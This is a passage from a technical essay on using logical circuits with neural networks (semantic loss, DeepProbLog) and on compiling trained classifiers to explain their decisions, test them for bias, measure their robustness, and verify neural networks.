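A PSDD learns its probabilities from records that are already in symbolic form. Much of the later work instead connects a circuit to a neural network that processes images or text. Darwiche mentions this only briefly in his 2020 paper, in one sentence saying that circuits can improve deep learning by injecting symbolic knowledge into it. Among other work, he cites "semantic loss", a method for training neural networks. He also cites DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with logic, but as an example of reducing questions about probability to counting. He wants "fusion" to replace "modular harmony" in AI teaching, but doesn't describe what a fused system would look like.

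His 2022 chapter explicitly presents circuits as useful for neurosymbolic AI. A program evaluates a circuit in one pass from inputs to output, as it does a neural network. Counting on a circuit uses only sums and products, so the result is differentiable, meaning that a program can calculate how a small change in any input would change the output. Neural networks learn from this kind of information. Darwiche adds that the old division in knowledge compilation between slow work done once in advance and fast answers afterwards matches the division between training a neural network and using it.

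Semantic loss lets a neural network learn from both data and rules. Suppose a network predicts one student's courses and outputs 30% for logic, 34% for knowledge representation, 82% for probability and 67% for AI. With these numbers as weights, the three branches of the course circuit add up to 0.26 + 0.13 + 0.38 = 0.77, which is the probability that the prediction obeys the rules if the four outputs are independent. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of this number, about 0.26, and it would be zero if the network put all its probability on allowed combinations. During training, a program adds the semantic loss to the network's ordinary error and adjusts the network to reduce both. Computing the semantic loss requires only the rules and the network's outputs, so it needs no labelled examples.

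DeepProbLog uses weighted counts to learn from indirect labels. In a standard test, a network receives images of two handwritten digits and a label that gives only their sum. If the sum is 3, the digits must be 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 3 and 0. The program uses the network's outputs to calculate the probability of each pair, adds up the four probabilities, and adjusts the network to increase the total. Over many examples, the network learns to recognise single digits, although none were labelled individually.

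Semantic loss makes forbidden outputs less likely but does not rule them out. A "semantic probabilistic layer" rules them out by having the neural network set the parameters of the circuit, which then produces the final prediction. As in a PSDD, forbidden outputs have probability zero whatever the network computes.

In *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies*, Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari (2026) tested both methods with rules from an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations they can have. In their running example, a network extracts facts about musicians from biographies. Under the ontology, nothing is both an artist and a record label, and only artists can influence artists. A confusing sentence might lead the network to assign a 34% probability to the claim that Dischord Records, a label, influenced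 the band The Smiths. The circuit outputs zero for that claim. With the network's 34% as a weight, the circuit computes a 66% probability that the extracted information is consistent with the ontology.

In experiments by Lazzari and colleagues, classifiers with either method gave consistent predictions more reliably than ordinary neural networks and DeepProbLog, and their performance was competitive or better. The circuit could also check facts against the ontology up to a thousand times faster than existing reasoning programs. But the researchers generated their test data from the circuit, so every example satisfied the rules. They note that semantic loss, unlike the layer, can tolerate an imprecise ontology, which gives a user who doubts some of the rules a reason to choose it and give up the layer's guarantee.

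### Exact or approximate counting

All these methods need a compiled circuit to count exactly, and *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) shows that compilation can fail even on small problems. In its main example, Sudoku, compiling the rules into an SDD works for a 4 × 4 board but fails for a 6 × 6 board, where a compiler for less restricted circuits, such as d4, still succeeds. No known compiler can handle the ordinary 9 × 9 board.

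The most common way around this is to calculate the probability of each rule separately and multiply the results, as if the rules were independent. For the alarm formula, with every variable equally likely to be true or false, this gives 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, but the correct probability is 1/2. With hundreds of overlapping rules, the error can be very large.

A network can often learn well even from such poor estimates. On tasks that involved judging or completing Sudoku boards made of handwritten digits, the crude method identified close to 99% of the digits correctly, about as many as the more careful methods. It did much worse at adding and multiplying long numbers, and nearly half of its training runs on the arithmetic tasks failed. The paper suggests that this is because arithmetic rules share hidden quantities. In long addition, the digit carried out of one column must equal the digit carried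 into the next. A program that treats the columns as unrelated allows the two to differ, so the network learns less about the digits from the label.

Better approximations exist, but their guarantees are limited. Leland and Choi (2025) prove in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits* that it is NP-hard (at least as hard as SAT) to approximate an arbitrary distribution with any type of model that can quickly compute the probability that a variable is true. This holds even if the model's probability for any event may be off by almost 0.25.

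The proof turns a SAT problem into a question about probability. Given any formula, it introduces a new variable Y and builds a second formula that is true when either Y is true and the original formula holds, or Y is false and all the other variables are true. It then picks one of the second formula's satisfying assignments at random. If the original formula is unsatisfiable, Y is never true. Otherwise, Y is true with probability at least one half. An approximation of this probability with an error below one quarter can distinguish the two cases, so it would solve SAT.

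This result concerns the worst case, so a method may still do well on particular problems. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* proposes one, called APRICOT, which stores each rule as a chain of small matrices, multiplies the chains together and compresses the result whenever it grows too large. Its estimates were orders of magnitude more accurate than those of the crude method, and networks trained with it did far better on long arithmetic. But on the 9 × 9 Sudoku, some heavily compressed versions could no longer tell valid boards from invalid ones, a failure that is easy to miss because they still gave nearly the right number of valid boards.

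## How can logic explain and check the decisions of a trained classifier?

Darwiche's third role for logic starts with a trained classifier. Like the insurer's point system, the classifier may use arithmetic and still match a Boolean formula. If a program can compile that formula into a tractable circuit, the circuit gives the same decision as the classifier on every possible input, and people can use it to answer questions about the classifier. Darwiche's examples include why a bank declined Maya's loan application, how much of the application would have to change to reverse the decision, and whether the bank will approve an applicant who differs from an approved one only in having a higher income.

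### Compiling a classifier

Hei Chan and Darwiche published a compiler for naive Bayes classifiers in 2003. These classifiers are Bayesian networks whose only arrows run from the class to each feature. Later compilers handled tree-shaped networks (2018) and networks of any shape (2019). Random forests are easier to turn into formulas because each tree is already a series of tests. A program writes each tree as a formula and adds a circuit that computes the majority vote.

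Darwiche's main example is a naive Bayes classifier that classifies a patient as pregnant or not from a blood test (B), a urine test (U) and a scan (S). In his 2023 tutorial on this third role, *Logic for Explainable AI*, the probability of pregnancy is 87% before any test, and the result is yes if the probability after all three tests is at least 90%.

A positive urine test and a negative blood test bring the probability to 94.8%, and the opposite results bring it to 92.4%. In both cases, a positive scan leads to a yes and a negative scan to a no. The same is true when both tests are negative, so the compiler can use the same piece of circuit for all three cases. When both tests are positive, the answer is yes whatever the scan shows. The classifier therefore computes S ∨ (B ∧ U), which is true when the scan is positive or when the blood and urine tests are both positive. The starting probability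 could be anywhere between 68.4% and 97% without changing any of the eight possible decisions.

*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) covers neural networks in which every input is 0 or 1 and every neuron outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. One neuron in the paper outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. Either A or B is enough if C is 0, but both are needed if C is 1, which gives the formula (¬C ∧ (A ∨ B)) ∨ (C ∧ A ∧ B). A program compiles each neuron into a circuit, connects the circuits in the same pattern as the neurons, and compiles the result into an SDD.

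Rounding a neuron's weights makes the neuron much easier to compile. Shi and colleagues trained single neurons with 256 inputs to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. With weights rounded to two digits, the neurons were still 98.6% accurate. With five digits, the compiler ran out of memory on all ten neurons they tried.

### Reasons for a decision

Suppose Susan tests positive on all three pregnancy tests and the classifier answers yes. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of her results that guarantees this answer whatever the other results are. The positive scan (S) is one sufficient reason, and the positive blood (B) and urine (U) tests together are the other. The complete reason joins them with "or", which gives S ∨ (B ∧ U).

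This is equivalent to (S ∨ B) ∧ (S ∨ U), and the two bracketed conditions are the necessary reasons. A necessary reason is a minimal condition whose violation can change the decision. If Susan's scan and blood test were both negative, S ∨ B would be violated, and the decision would change to no because only her urine test would be positive. No single changed result is enough to change the decision, so its robustness is 2. A patient whose only positive result is the scan gets the same decision, but S is the single reason and the robustness is 1.

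Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, derived necessary reasons from the complete reason and showed that they match what other researchers call contrastive explanations. Darwiche's 2020 survey does not include necessary reasons.

A decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons, so listing them all is often impractical. The complete reason contains them all, and a program can extract it in linear time from a suitable circuit. In one suitable form, which mirrors decomposability, the inputs of every or-gate share no variables. The program then only has to delete every circuit input that is false in the case being explained.

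The alarm formula, (A ∨ G) ∧ (¬A ∨ L), already has this form. Suppose an insurer covers exactly the buildings that satisfy it, and one building has an alarm, a guard and locked doors. For this building, ¬A is false, and deleting it leaves (A ∨ G) ∧ L. The insurer covers the building because its doors are locked and it has an alarm or a guard.

Features with more than two values need a broader notion of a reason. In another example from the tutorial, a decision tree answers yes for a person aged 42 with a body mass index (BMI) of 28. The tree only compares age and BMI with a few thresholds, so a program can replace the numbers with intervals without changing the tree's decisions. The complete reason just repeats the case, saying that the person is at least 40 and has a BMI from 27 up to 30. A "general reason" may also use weaker facts that follow from the case. In this example, the general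 reason is that the person is at least 18 with a BMI of at least 27, or at least 40 with a BMI of at least 25.

When a classifier can make more than two decisions, a person may want to know how to reach a particular one. Someone who gets a small loan wants to know what would have led to a large one, but a change that only undoes the decision might lead to a refusal. The program therefore merges "small loan" and "declined" into one class and finds the necessary reasons for belonging to it. Any change that takes the applicant out of the merged class leads to a large loan.

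### Testing for bias

Darwiche also uses sufficient reasons to test for bias. His example is an admissions classifier with five features. One of them, whether the applicant comes from a rich hometown, is "protected", meaning that decisions should not depend on it. He calls a decision biased if changing only protected features would reverse it, and a classifier biased if it makes at least one biased decision.

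The classifier admits Robin, and the decision has five sufficient reasons, three of which include the hometown. Each of the other two guarantees admission regardless of hometown, so the decision is not biased. The classifier itself is biased, however. Sufficient reasons are minimal, so without the hometown, the remaining facts in any of the three no longer guarantee admission. The classifier must therefore reject some applicant who shares those facts, and it would admit that applicant if their hometown matched Robin's.

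The classifier also admits Scott, but all four sufficient reasons for that decision include his hometown. His other features do not guarantee admission, so the decision is biased: the classifier would reject Scott if his hometown were not rich.

These conclusions are proved for every possible applicant, and an auditor could not establish them from a sample of past decisions. But they cover only direct use of the protected feature. For example, a classifier that never receives the hometown could favour applicants from expensive schools and still pass the test.

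### Three pixels out of 256

The survey's image examples come from Shi and colleagues, who compiled small networks that classify handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. One network distinguishes 0s from 1s with 98.74% accuracy. For one image of a 0, the shortest sufficient reason is three white pixels. As long as those three stay white, the network classifies the image as a 0 whatever the other 253 pixels are. The team filled in the other pixels to make the image look like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0. They conclude that the network had learned which pixels best separate the training images, without learning the conceptual difference between the digits.

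Shi and colleagues also used the same circuit to study the network as a whole. They found that some pixels never affect the decision and that most pixels can change it in only one direction. A bank would want to prove, similarly, that a higher income can never turn a loan classifier's approval into a denial.

They then compared two networks that distinguish 1s from 2s by calculating each network's average robustness over all possible inputs. For the pregnancy classifier, this average is 9/8, because Susan's combination of results has a robustness of 2 and the other seven have 1. The images have 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs, about 10⁷⁷, which is too many for a program to check one by one. The program instead starts with a circuit for all images that the network classifies as, for example, a 1. From this it builds a circuit for the images that would stay in the set after a change to any single pixel,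 and repeats the step on the smaller set. Counting the satisfying assignments in each round shows how many images have each level of robustness.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Edges in the SDD | 3,653 | 440 |
| Highest robustness of any input | 27 | 13 |
| Average robustness over all inputs | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Average robustness over test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

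Darwiche uses the averages over all inputs to show that two networks with similar accuracy can differ greatly in robustness. But nearly all of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs are patterns that nobody would recognise as a digit. On the test images, Network 1 is still more robust, but by a factor of 1.7 instead of 3.3. The average number of well-chosen pixel flips needed to change its decision on a real digit is less than five. The survey omits these less impressive figures, although they were in the paper it cites. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023), which uses the same digits and a similar network, measures robustness on sample images.

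### Ruling out impossible cases

Inputs that never occur also affect explanations, because a sufficient reason has to guarantee the decision for them too. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) shows how to exclude them. Its example uses the rules for the four courses from the PSDD example. A company's classifier invites a student for an interview who took probability (P) and AI (A) but not logic (L) or knowledge representation (K). Without the rules, the only sufficient reason is ¬L ∧ P ∧ A. But nobody can take AI without probability, so ¬L ∧ A is enough. For a student who took all four courses, K alone replaces two longer reasons, L ∧ K and K ∧ P.

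Gorji and Rubin's method explains the formula "if the rules hold, the classifier answers yes" instead of the classifier's own formula. Impossible combinations then count as a yes, so they can't stop a reason from guaranteeing a yes. They prove that every reason found without the rules contains one found with them, so adding the rules can shorten reasons but never lengthens them. Reasons are longest when impossible combinations count as a no.

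*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) similarly adds background knowledge to the explanations a solver finds. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) argues that excluding impossible cases is not enough, because dependencies between features can also create dependencies between explanations.

This approach needs a formula for the rules, and nobody has one for "looks like a digit". Such a formula would make the average robustness more meaningful, but it would not solve the problem with the network that relied on three pixels. A guarantee that holds for all images also holds for those that look like digits, so three pixels, or perhaps fewer, would still be enough to determine the network's decision.

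### Solvers and approximations

A program can also find an exact sufficient reason without compiling the classifier. In 2019, Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and João Marques-Silva proposed using a solver to do this, and called the result an abductive explanation. In a simple version, the program starts with all of Susan's results fixed and tries to free them one at a time. It frees the scan and uses the solver to check whether any scan result could change the answer. None could, because the blood and urine tests are positive, so the scan stays free. Freeing the blood test as well could change the answer, so the program fixes it again, and the same happens with the urine test. This leaves B ∧ U. If the program had started with the blood test, it would have found S.

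Each step only checks whether a change exists, which is a problem in NP. Computing average robustness requires counting, which is harder. Shi and colleagues therefore accept that solver-based methods are inherently more scalable, but argue for compilation because it supports more powerful analysis. Someone who wants only one reason for one decision has little need to compile the classifier into a circuit.

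Anchors, a method that Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2018, only has to query the classifier. It looks for a few feature values that make the decision very likely. Darwiche treats its results as approximate sufficient reasons. Some are "optimistic", because they leave out a feature needed to guarantee the decision, and others are "pessimistic", because they include features that make no difference. Such methods work on larger classifiers but cannot guarantee their answers. A compromise is to ask for a reason that guarantees the decision with a stated probability. According to *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025), such reasons can be arbitrarily smaller than the smallest sufficient reason.

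### How large a classifier can be

Compilers for Bayesian networks have improved a great deal. In *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Zhang and Darwiche (2026) tested a new compiler on 554 problems with 13 to 30 features and a limit of four hours each. It solved 492, while the 2019 compiler solved 166. The new compiler arranges the features in a tree and stops exploring a branch once the values chosen so far determine the decision. On one problem with 22 features, the time fell from almost seven hours to 30 seconds, and a circuit with 2,453 nodes represented the decisions on all 4,194,304 possible cases.

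These classifiers are still small. Two of the five benchmark networks have 60 and 117 potential features, but the researchers used at most 30 of them.

For larger neural networks, researchers have mostly stopped using circuits but still look for provable reasons for decisions. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) explain decisions of image networks with up to 17.2 million parameters and 230,000 activations (points where a network's response can switch between two straight lines). They write that comparable explanations guaranteed to be minimal had been hard to compute beyond tens of activations.

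However, the guarantee is weaker than Darwiche's. The decision is guaranteed to stay the same only if the pixels in the explanation keep their values and no other pixel changes by more than a small fixed amount. The program also runs out of time on many pixels and labels them "unknown". On colour photographs, with a network of about 25,000 activations, it took 19 minutes per image, compared with two and a half hours for the standard kind of explanation. The average explanation contained 462 pixels, of which 252 were unknown.

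*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) saves time by first shrinking the network so that any sufficient reason for the small network also holds for the original. That reason may be longer than necessary, so the method gradually restores detail to the network to shorten it.

There is a competition for programs that prove a neural network's decisions are robust. A typical task is to prove that no small change to a given image alters the decision. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the latest edition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Its benchmarks included the image network VGGNet16 and a vision transformer. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds on the network's outputs and, when the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases. The organisers still describe the verification of neural networks as an open problem.

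Language models are much further beyond what these methods can handle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 pieces. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) proves facts about one small part of a model the size of GPT-2, which chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Somani first had to rebuild the model, which included removing its normalization steps and replacing some of its learned attention with short programs.

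A solver then proved that a path with three connections chooses the right mark for each of 1,280 prompts, and that small disturbances to the values at the end of the path do not change the choice. Running the path on all the prompts could check the first claim, so the solver matters more for the second, which covers infinitely many disturbances. In a similar task with brackets, no small part of the model was exactly right on every prompt, and Somani had to keep all 144 attention heads. Somani stresses that the proofs cover only the rebuilt model and those prompts.

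*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead approximates a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with a simpler machine that has finitely many states. A program can then test that machine's behaviour, but the formal guarantees apply only to a restricted kind of transformer.

### Trained systems as a subject for logic

Darwiche concludes from this third role that symbolic descriptions can capture the behaviour of some trained systems, even though they may be too brittle to capture parts of the real world. When a system's inputs and outputs are discrete, the description can be exact. He describes trained systems as new inhabitants of the real world, and suggests treating them more as a subject for logical and causal reasoning than as a competitor to it.

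The causal part of this claim is about what happens inside the system. A positive scan causes the pregnancy classifier to answer yes, but it does not cause the pregnancy. A researcher can study how the scan affects the answer even if the classifier has learned nothing about what causes pregnancy. For the same reason, a proof about the classifier does not show that its answer is correct.

This kind of exact reasoning requires inputs and outputs that are discrete or can be discretized without changing any decision. Numeric features in a decision tree can be discretized this way because the tree only compares them with thresholds, which divide each feature's range into a short list of intervals. A neural network that combines real-valued inputs generally has no such list. Compiling the classifier must also be feasible, and compilation is NP-hard even for a single neuron.
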